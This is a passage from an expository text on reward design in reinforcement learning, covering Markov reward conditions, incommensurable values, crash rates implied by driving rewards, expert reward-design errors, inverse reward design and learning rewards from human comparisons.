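where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The shared step can shrink the difference between the two futures, by the same factor whatever they are, but cannot reverse it. If you would rather spend the day at the beach than in a museum, you should not change your mind because you ate breakfast first. People violate this condition when they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. The 30 days of waiting are the same for both sums, and yet they reverse the choice. This is the hyperbolic discounting that can lead someone to put off a tedious paper. People can also have good reasons to violate the condition. A nurse wants a patient in pain to have a painkiller, but not if the patient had one ten minutes ago.

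Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking has a Markov reward function exactly when it meets all five conditions, and they formalised the theorem in Lean. The ranking also determines the discount, so the engineer who picked γ = 0.9 for the delivery robot was deciding part of the hospital's goal.

The laboratory cases are weaker evidence against the reward hypothesis than they may seem. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a goal from the behaviour of people pursuing it, and most people who noticed that their preferences among three flats were circular would call that a mistake. The Allais choices are harder to dismiss, because some people stand by them after hearing the argument against them. The limit on waiting-room trips and the rule about painkillers are not mistakes, and a hospital would want to keep both.

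### A task with no Markov reward

Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no Markov reward function, and an example with only two decisions shows why. A robot goes down two corridors in turn on its way to the ward, and it can keep left or right in each. The staff do not mind which side it uses, but they want it to use the same side in both so that they know where to walk.

Let a and b be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and c and d the same for the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four policies have these returns:

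| Policy | Return | If only left earns 1 | If both sides earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left (acceptable) | a + 0.9c | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Right, right (acceptable) | b + 0.9d | 0 | 1.9 |
| Left, right | a + 0.9d | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Right, left | b + 0.9c | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The returns of the two acceptable policies sum to a + b + 0.9c + 0.9d, and so do the returns of the two mixed policies. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, V, then the returns of the mixed policies also sum to 2V. Neither return can exceed V, so both equal V. Any reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the mixed ones optimal too.

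Allowing the acceptable policies to have different returns, as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable policy, does not help here, because the two sums would then differ. It does help with some other tasks. If the staff object only to the robot keeping right in both corridors, the engineer can reward keeping left, as in the third column of the table. The three acceptable policies then have different returns, but all are above 0, the return for keeping right twice.

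An engineer could also choose one side, such as the left, and reward the robot only for keeping to it. This is often sensible, since the robot will then behave acceptably. But it replaces "be consistent" with "keep left", which is a worse instruction in a hospital where everyone else keeps right.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward function, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Because the tasks were random, the results do not show how often the problem arises for tasks that people want done.

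Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward function or showing that none exists. To use it, an engineer has to know the environment and be able to state which policies are acceptable. Even then, a task may have a suitable reward function for each of two buildings but no single one that works in both.

### Adding memory to the state

The corridor task violates the condition on time because the right choice in the second corridor depends on what the robot did in the first. The usual fix is to add the missing fact to the state. The engineer splits "second corridor" into "second corridor after keeping left" and "second corridor after keeping right", and gives a reward of 1 for staying on the same side. Both consistent policies now have a return of 0.9, and both mixed policies have a return of 0. Adding the time since the last dose to the state fixes the painkiller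 example in the same way.

An agent may also need memory to produce predictable results. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives the highest average total, 1.5. But if the goal is to avoid variation, the agent should choose the opposite of the number it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if its state records the first number.

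In principle, memory can solve the problem for any goal that meets the first four conditions. The reward for each step is then the amount by which that step changes the value of the whole history. But a person or program has to remember that history, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly. If the robot passes through 20 corridors and its state records every earlier choice, it has 1,048,575 states to learn about. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning.

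A *reward machine* keeps only the part of the history that affects the reward. It has a small set of modes, and rules that specify which events change the mode and what reward follows each change. The corridor task needs four modes: no side chosen yet, left so far, right so far, and mixed. With 20 corridors, there are at most 80 combinations of corridor and mode. But the engineer has to know in advance which events matter, and a program has to detect them. This is easy when the only relevant event is which side of a corridor the robot used. It would be much harder when the task is washing a patient whose comfort today depends on how roughly somebody handled her last week.

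### Whether one number is enough

Whether a reward should be a single number, or scalar, became a public dispute in 2021. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would have to learn to recognise dirty utensils, handle them and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues distinguish this claim from the reward hypothesis, but it also relies on scalar rewards. They hold that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. According to the forum post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, co-author Sutton had said more bluntly in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

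Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted sums cannot express every reasonable trade-off. Suppose a robot that washes patients has three methods. The first scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for comfort, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. If cleanliness has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the methods are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always worth at least 5, so the third never ranks highest, although most patients would choose it.

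This example counts against weighted sums but not against single-number scores in general. The engineer could score each wash by the lower of its two results, which is 4 for the balanced method and 0 for the others. But the lower of two totals is not a sum over steps, so the robot would have to wait until the end of the wash for its reward, or its state would have to include the totals so far.

Vamplew and colleagues recommend keeping the objectives separate, so that the agent receives a list of numbers at each step. It can then learn a range of policies, each suited to a different trade-off, and a person or a rule selects one. If the hospital's priorities change, the robot can switch policies without much new training, whereas an agent that has only received the combined number has to be retrained. Separate objectives also make it easier to explain the robot's actions, and to recognise an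 unfamiliar trade-off and refer it to a person. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

A list of rewards lets people see the options before they weigh the rewards against each other, which is an advantage, but someone still has to weigh them to choose a policy before the robot moves. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that lists of rewards can express goals that a scalar cannot, but add that such goals always violate at least one of the five conditions. That is a good objection if the conditions define rationality, but a weak one if the goal is a sensible rule such as the limit on waiting-room trips.

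Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, take a position between the two camps. They credit the reward hypothesis with much of the field's success, but point out that writing a Markov reward function forces the goal to obey all five conditions. They ask designers to consider whether that is appropriate, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, such as constraints and logical formulas. They question completeness at greatest length, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that are hard to compare.

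### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Philosophers call values *incommensurable* when they have no common measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the term can mean that no scale shows how much better one thing is than another, or that no scale even puts them in order. Only the second meaning directly violates completeness. Even when two values lack a common unit, particular choices between them can be easy. In an example from Chang, quoted in the forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a state policy of proportional punishment (justice) does more for political legitimacy than a traffic warden's decision not to write a parking ticket (mercy).

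Other choices stay hard even when one option improves slightly. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) considers a choice between careers in accounting and skydiving, where neither seems better to the person choosing. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make accounting the better one. But another $100 a year would not settle the choice, so the careers are not equal, although neither is better.

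Chang argues that the careers are still comparable. A miserable accounting job is clearly worse than a good career in skydiving. Suppose the accounting job improves in many small steps until it is the career in the original choice. It seems implausible that any one small step could make the two careers incomparable, so they should still be comparable at the end. Chang therefore argues for a fourth relation, in which two options are *on a par*.

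Both arguments have weak points. There may be a correct ranking of the two careers that is hard to find, and the person may simply not know it. The argument from small steps also resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to matter but removing enough of them does.

If Chang is right, a reward function cannot represent such choices faithfully, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Suppose an engineer thinks that sparing the patients on crutches and delivering a dose on time are on a par, and gives each of them 5. A reward of 0.01 for saving battery power would then determine the choice on every trip. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, Chang calls forcing a ranking on such options "a kind of value distortion", which becomes misalignment when a machine acts on it at scale. She wants machines to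 recognise hard choices and present them to people, who can settle them by committing to one of the options.

In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, McCay warns that it may be difficult to align an agent that must choose between outcomes it cannot compare on a shared scale. A common reply is that people make such trade-offs whenever they act. One reader of the post argued that every action has some chance of sacrificing one value for another, so if the values were truly incomparable, nobody would ever have a reason to do anything. The reader added that we should give some probability to the values being comparable, and that only this possibility can guide our choices.

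The reply is persuasive about machines, because a delivery robot has to take one route or the other, and its choices over a year imply some rate of exchange between late doses and disturbed patients. It is less persuasive about people, since the nurse may weigh the two differently from day to day. A reward function applies the same rate every day, and the engineer may never have worked out what it is.

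### The crash rate a driving reward accepts

Rewards for self-driving cars show that such an implied rate can be far from what anyone would choose. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 published studies that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. The things that matter about a drive, such as progress, fuel and comfort, have no obvious common unit.

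Even a single goal can be hard to add up across trips. Suppose a taxi service's reward for progress is the fraction of each route completed. A service that always drops passengers off halfway then earns the same average reward as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

To find out how many crashes a reward function accepts, they compare three trips. In the first the car reaches its destination, in the second it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. If G is the return of each trip, there may be a probability of success, p, at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

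G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

This is the break-even point from the continuity condition. If the car succeeds with probability greater than p, it gets more reward on average by driving than by staying parked, even though it sometimes crashes.

One of the ten studies, by David Isele and colleagues in 2018, trained a simulated car to get through road junctions. The reward was −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful trip covers about 20 metres in 4 seconds, and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit.

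| Trip | Reward for time | Reward for outcome | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 × −0.01 = −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 × −0.01 = −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Parked | 100 × −0.01 = −1 | 0 | −1 |

Driving breaks even with staying parked when the probability of a successful trip is p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five successful trips for every crash. Five 20-metre trips, plus the half trip that ends in the crash, total about 110 metres. Under this reward function, a car that crashes every 120 metres scores higher than one that stays parked.

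For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about once every 2,000 km. Of the nine reward functions they could calculate a rate for, the strictest allows a crash every 1.02 km, which is 2,000 times the teenagers' rate. The junction reward allows roughly 18,000 times their rate. Its penalty for a collision would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to match the teenagers.

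The accepted crash rate also depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. In a version of the junction task where obstacles block the car's view, the limit is 60 seconds, so a parked car loses 3 points instead of 1. If everything else stays the same, the accepted rate becomes one crash every 48 metres.

Most of the published rewards failed the checks that Knox and colleagues applied:

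| Check | Rewards that failed |
|---|---|
| Does staying parked score higher than crashing halfway? | 7 of 9 |
| Does the reward demand safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's? | 9 of 9 |
| Does the reward avoid unsafe hints about how to drive? | At least 13 of 19 |

One of the seven that failed the first check gives 1 point for each metre of progress. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashes halfway through a 1 km drive earns 501 points, while a car that stays parked earns 0. The hints in the last row include rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane or for overtaking, which can conflict with driving safely.

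These figures rest on rough assumptions about speeds and distances, but better estimates would hardly change the conclusion because the gap between the crash rates the rewards accept and those of human drivers is so large. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The figures also do not measure how often the trained cars crashed. A car that can avoid a crash without giving up much reward still scores higher by doing so, so the accepted crash rate matters most when the safer choice is slow or means not driving at all.

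The designers had a practical reason for their small penalties. A car that is still learning crashes often, and if each crash subtracts 180,000 points from its reward, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its proper value. The designers who described their methods adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

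Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing everything in money, so that all parts of the reward share a unit. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.6 million for each death prevented. The hospital could use that figure for its delivery robot, but it would still have to put a price on sparing a patient on crutches from having to step aside.

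## How experts go wrong when they write reward functions

Specialists designed those driving rewards, but driving has no agreed score for measuring exactly how far the rewards fell short. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave trained people a much simpler task with an exact measure of success, so the researchers could tell with certainty when a reward was wrong.

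They also asked 24 experienced practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function. Of these, 92% had used trial and error, which means writing a reward, training an agent on it, watching what the agent does and changing the reward.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

The task is a version of Singh and colleagues' grid that has walls, food in one corner and water in another. An agent lives for 200 steps, and on each step it moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and as before it cannot eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The true measure is again the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back to the water.

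The designer sets a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true measure is [0, 0, 1, 1], in that order. A participant could have entered those numbers as the rewards, because every available algorithm could learn from them.

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four US research universities. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed an in-depth course on it. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. Participants received $40, plus $10 if their submitted design produced one of the ten best agents. The first 12 participants struggled with a grid of 36 squares, so the rest used a grid of 16.

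To check a submission, the researchers calculated the best policy for the participant's reward function. They then compared how long the agent stayed fed under that policy with how long it stayed fed under the best policy for the true measure.

| Grid | Participants | Correct with food and water in adjacent corners | Correct with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 squares | 12 | 10 | 4 |
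| 16 squares | 18 | 15 | 10 |

53% of the participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. All but one (97%) had used *shaping*, which means adding rewards for intermediate progress, such as quenching thirst.

The participants had reason to use shaping, since it can speed up learning and the bonus depended on performance. They also had little chance to find their mistakes. The program placed the food and water at random for each training run, and a third of the possible arrangements put them in opposite corners, which was the harder case. Someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing it. But five of the 30 reward functions failed even in the easier case.

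### A reward for drinking forever

Participant P25 submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. This ranking sounds sensible, because a thirsty agent cannot eat.

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller grid, and the agent reaches it without getting thirsty. It then eats ten times on average before thirst returns, and the last meal leaves it fed but thirsty. Ignoring discounting, and assuming that constant drinking keeps thirst away, the trip compares with staying at the water as follows:

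| What the agent does | Steps | P25's reward | Steps not hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the food | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 | 0 |
| Eats without getting thirsty | 9 | 9 × 1.0 = 9.0 | 9 |
| Eats and gets thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Walks back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1.0 = −9.0 | 0 |
| Drinks | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | **2.65** | **10** |
| **Stays at the water and drinks** | **29** | **8.7** | **0** |

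Under P25's reward function, an agent that only drinks earns 60 over 200 steps but scores zero on the true measure. Staying at the water earns the agent more than three times as much as travelling to the food, and this is the comparison most favourable to the trip. The agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food on 61% of attempts. When the food is three steps away, though, the two options are nearly even.

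P25 could not have fixed this just by changing the 0.3 to 0. The nine steps back at −1 would cancel out the meals, so the trip would earn −0.35, which is less than the 0 for staying. Another participant, P5, noticed this problem during the session and concluded that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large.

Most participants made some form of P25's mistake. In the transcripts, 83% chose rewards by rating how good each state was, but a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. A mildly good state can therefore be worth more than the best state if the agent can stay in it indefinitely. Only 30% of participants mentioned accumulation or how often the agent would be in each state. Booth and colleagues consider this mistake the main cause of the incorrect rewards.

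Experts did not always avoid problems they knew about. P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives a reward of 0.5 in that state. When the food is nine steps away, the agent earns more by staying at the water (14.5) than by making a successful trip to the food (14.05).

The potentials that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed would have avoided this problem. If being free of thirst has a potential of 1 and γ is 0.99, the agent gains 0.99 when it quenches its thirst and loses 1 when thirst returns. It loses 0.01 per step while it stays free of thirst, so it gains nothing by waiting at the water.

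The study covers one small task, and 29 of the 30 participants were students. Experienced engineers might do better, especially with more than an hour. But real tasks usually have more than four numbers to set and no true measure to check them against. The driving rewards that favoured crashing halfway over staying parked contain the same kind of mistake.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

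A designer who adjusts a reward until the agent does well may be adapting it to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward function *overfitted* if it beats some alternative with the algorithms and settings the designer tried but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of them.

To find out how common this is, they tested 5,196 reward functions, each made of four numbers between −1 and 1. They trained ten agents on each under several settings of the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates. They then ranked the reward functions by how long the agents were not hungry during training.

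The rankings were nearly unrelated. Their rank correlations, which would be 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, were between 0.04 and 0.12. A reward function that beat another under one setting therefore had only a 52 to 56% chance of beating it under a different setting. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each score averages only ten agents. But some differences were far too large to be noise. The researchers trained 1,000 more agents per setting on the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1]. With a discount factor of 0.8, these agents were free of hunger for about 94,000 of the 400,000 training steps, compared with about 13,000 with a discount factor of 0.99.

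A smaller test compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions that participants had written. Only one of the six pairs of algorithms had the same top-ranked reward function, which was the true measure, [0, 0, 1, 1].

The participants overfitted too. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier arrangements, 15 (68%) had earlier written one that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was four extra steps without hunger per 200-step life, so the 68% includes mild cases. In a more severe case, an early attempt by P20, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], kept one algorithm's agent free of hunger for an average of 28 steps per life. With the function P20 submitted, [−5, 15, 5, 100], the average was 0.2. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change which policy is best, but large rewards can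 disrupt learning in an algorithm whose settings suit small ones.

Overfitting also makes research results less reliable. If a team tunes a reward for its own algorithm and then uses it to test another algorithm, the other algorithm may do worse because of the reward. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward that states the task and another that can be adjusted to help the agent learn. Researchers would then compare all algorithms by the first reward and adjust the second for each algorithm.

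### Treating a written reward as evidence

If experts often write the wrong reward, a machine should perhaps not take what they write literally. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed, treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind:

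P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's environment, and β measures how skilled the designer is. This resembles the Boltzmann model of a person choosing a route, except that the designer chooses a reward function. The robot applies the formula in reverse to work out which true rewards are plausible.

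Suppose the hospital moves its delivery robot to a new wing, where the short route to the ward crosses an isolation room. Under the written reward, without discounting, the short route earns 7 and the long route earns 5. The written reward gives 0 for crossing an isolation room only because the old building had none. A true value of −20, 0 or 20 would have led to the same behaviour in the old building, so the written 0 is not evidence for any of these values. The old building did have a waiting room, so the written penalty for crossing it is some evidence of the true value.

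The robot's route depends on how it handles its uncertainty. If it averages over the three values, the short route is worth 7 and it drives through the isolation room. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it plan for the worst plausible value, which makes the short route worth −13, so the robot goes around the room.

They tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid whose designer had planned for grass, dirt and a target but not for lava. Robots that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while robots that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In one version, two sensors had always given matching readings during training, but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The robot using inverse reward design went to a target that registered as one on both sensors. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements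 of each square. It did worse when a program first sorted each square into one of the three familiar types, because inferring the plausible rewards from behaviour planned on the sorted squares is harder than working from the raw measurements.

This caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer about them. They chose the written rewards themselves, at random or by hand, so their experiments did not test the method on real people's mistakes. The Hungry Thirsty study supports part of their assumption, because 11 of the 16 incorrect rewards worked in the easier arrangements. The other five failed even there, so the method would start from bad behaviour in those cases. The method also treats a designer's errors as random, but most participants in the study made the same one. It could correct for this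 error if it accounted for people's tendency to rate states.

### Designing for one environment at a time

A reward that works in one building may fail in another, and fixing it for the second can break it in the first. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment. A program then uses the formula from inverse reward design to treat each reward as evidence about a single true reward, and multiplies the resulting probabilities.

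The researchers compared designing a separate reward for each environment with writing a single reward for all of them. In one study, 30 people set rewards for five grid maps. In another, 60 people set four weights that controlled how close a simulated robot arm came to a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. On average, separate design took 51.4% less time, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new environments, it reduced the reward lost through imperfect actions by 69.8%. The advantage remained when the researchers applied the same inference to the single reward, so the inference alone cannot explain it.

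In further experiments on the grid maps, which used five kinds of terrain in total, the method helped most when each map contained three or four kinds. Both methods were easy with two kinds per map, and with all five the designer had to balance all of them at once anyway. The method saved time with five maps, but not significantly with three, seven or nine.

The participants were online workers, not experts. Ratner and colleagues showed them the path the robot should take, so the workers only had to find numbers that produced that path. A hospital engineer would first have to decide what the robot should do in each building, which may be the harder part.

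Someone also has to choose the environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that searches for environments where seeing the designer's next reward would most reduce uncertainty about the true one. In Hungry Thirsty, a designer who had seen only adjacent corners would probably soon get a grid with opposite ones. In a study where 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for a simulated car changing lanes, the method led to fewer violations, such as collisions, than choosing environments at random or by how crowded the road was. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other cars where the current reward led to a crash. The method needs a simulator and can find only problems that the simulator includes.

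### Checking a reward against ranked trajectories

Training an agent is a slow way to find out that a reward is wrong. The *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced, lets a designer check a reward before any training. A person who knows the task ranks some trajectories from best to worst. A program calculates the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward and ranks them by that. The coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

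σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a driving reward gives a safe trip a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The two rankings of the four options (a safe trip, the parked car, this driver and a crash) agree on five of the six pairs, so Kendall's rank correlation coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

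The coefficient compares whole trajectories, so it can detect the mistake that most Hungry Thirsty participants made. Anyone who wants the agent fed would rank P25's 29-step trip to the food above 29 steps of drinking. P25's reward ranks the drinking higher, which lowers the coefficient. Adding a potential to the reward or multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient, provided the trajectories in each pair start the same way.

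Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose the better of two ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. When they saw only the reward functions and the ranked trajectories, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and just over half did no better than guessing. With the coefficient, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and their rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. But the coefficient nearly revealed the correct answers, because the "expert" ranking came from the same true measure that determined them, and few real tasks have such a reliable expert.

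A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), was more realistic. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had picked the better attempt in each of 148 pairs of clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All the participants could see the returns their current weights gave both attempts in each pair, but only six also saw the coefficient.

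Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five's. The group with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference was statistically significant, but with so few people the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Both groups could see which pairs their weights got wrong, so the gain apparently came from having a single score to improve.

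The usefulness of a high coefficient depends on which trajectories people ranked. If nobody ranks one in which the agent drinks forever, a reward can favour that behaviour and still have a high coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking trajectories that differ widely. In Hungry Thirsty, 12 such trajectories gave nearly the same results as 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the racing game, the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons before it predicted comfortably better than chance which reward would produce the preferred driver. A full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 comparisons, so the two results are closer than the figures 12 and 100 suggest.

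Even with the coefficient, the Lunar Lander participants changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program find the eight weights by maximising a smoothed version of the coefficient over all 148 comparisons. Agents trained with these weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained with weights from participants who had used the coefficient. Agents trained with the simulation's standard reward landed there 100% of the time. The program removed the need to set weights by hand, but a person still had to watch the clips and pick the better attempt in each pair.

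## Using human judgements and written criteria in place of a formula

Instead of writing a reward by hand, an engineer can train a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from people's judgements of what the agent does. It predicts how people would judge new behaviour, and the agent receives that prediction as its reward. Alternatively, people can write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good result, and a language model checks each result against it. Neither method requires a formula for what makes a bath gentle or a letter comforting. But the agent still maximises a number, and that number may not match what people want.

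### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. For example, people can judge a one-legged robot's attempts at a backflip even though they can't show it how to do one. Having a person reward every attempt would be impractical because an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. The researchers therefore trained a reward model on a small number of human judgements and used it to reward the agent as it practised.

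Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and adjusts its policy to increase the reward predicted by a reward model. A program picks pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices so far. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

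To connect rewards with choices, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards in clips A and B. This is the Boltzmann model of noisy choice with two options and β set to 1.

Suppose a nurse compares two clips of the delivery robot, and the reward model's predicted rewards add up to 3 for clip A and 2 for clip B. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that she prefers A is e/(e + 1), about 73%. If the difference were 3, the probability would be 95%. The model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to her choice, which is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. Training reduces the average error over all the choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters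 make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in less than an hour. They did not know how to write a reward for this by hand. Their evidence of success is a video, since they had no formula to score the backflips.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested learning from human comparisons on eight standard robotics tasks. Each task had a known reward, which was hidden from the agent and used to measure its success. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. A four-legged robot did better, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert, the agent never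 got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

The method was cheap. Making about 5,000 comparisons took five hours of work, which would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost $25.

### What comparisons leave out

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two totals. Totals of 103 and 102 give the same 73% probability as totals of 3 and 2, so we cannot tell from the nurse's choices which pair is right. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero.

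That is harmless if every trial lasts equally long, but the delivery robot's trip ends when it reaches the ward. Adding 3 to each of its original rewards gives +2 for a step and +13 for arriving. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the nurse's choices fit both reward functions equally well. Under the original rewards, the robot did better by crossing the waiting room than by staying in the pharmacy forever. Under the new rewards and the same discount factor, crossing has a return of 14.90 and staying has a return of 20, so the robot never leaves.

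In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) report that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments, and suggest that it may partly explain why many researchers make all trials the same length. Christiano and colleagues instead did so because ending a trial when the robot falls over gives away part of the task.

A reward model also cannot learn about anything that raters don't see. The standard rewards for the robotics tasks penalise large motor forces, which are invisible in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty. This is reasonable in a simulation. But a nurse who compares two videos of a robot washing a patient cannot see how hard the sponge presses, so the reward model will learn to favour washing that looks gentle, even if the sponge presses too hard.

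Raters also have to see the behaviour the agent ends up with. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, some agents playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the real reward from the early clips. Collecting comparisons throughout training gives raters a chance to reject such behaviour when it appears.

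### Whether people compare sums of reward

The formula assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues doubt this, because people also consider where a clip starts and where it leads. For example, one clip might show a car scraping a wall while escaping a crash, and another a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit. Most people would prefer the first clip, even though only the first car has lost any reward so far.

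Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Without chance or discounting,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best return available from a state. Suppose every step costs the delivery robot 1 and it starts ten steps from the ward. In one clip it takes two steps towards the ward, and in the other it takes two steps away:

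| Clip | Sum of rewards | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the ward | −2 | −10 | −8 | 0 |
| Away from the ward | −2 | −10 | −12 | 4 |

The two clips have the same total reward, so the usual model predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either. If the model uses regret instead of total reward, it predicts a 98% chance that the rater chooses the first. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips and expects readers to prefer the one with less regret.

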